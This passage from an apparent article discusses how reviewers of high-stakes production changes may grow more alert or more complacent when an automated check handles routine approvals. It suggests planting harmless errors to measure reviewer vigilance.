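That difference matters most for the actions that still reach a person. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on. If the check handles everything else, these reviewers will answer fewer prompts and may be more alert when one appears. They will also have less practice, and may assume the check has already dealt with anything dangerous. An organisation could find out which effect is stronger by planting harmless errors in those reviews and counting how many the reviewers catch.
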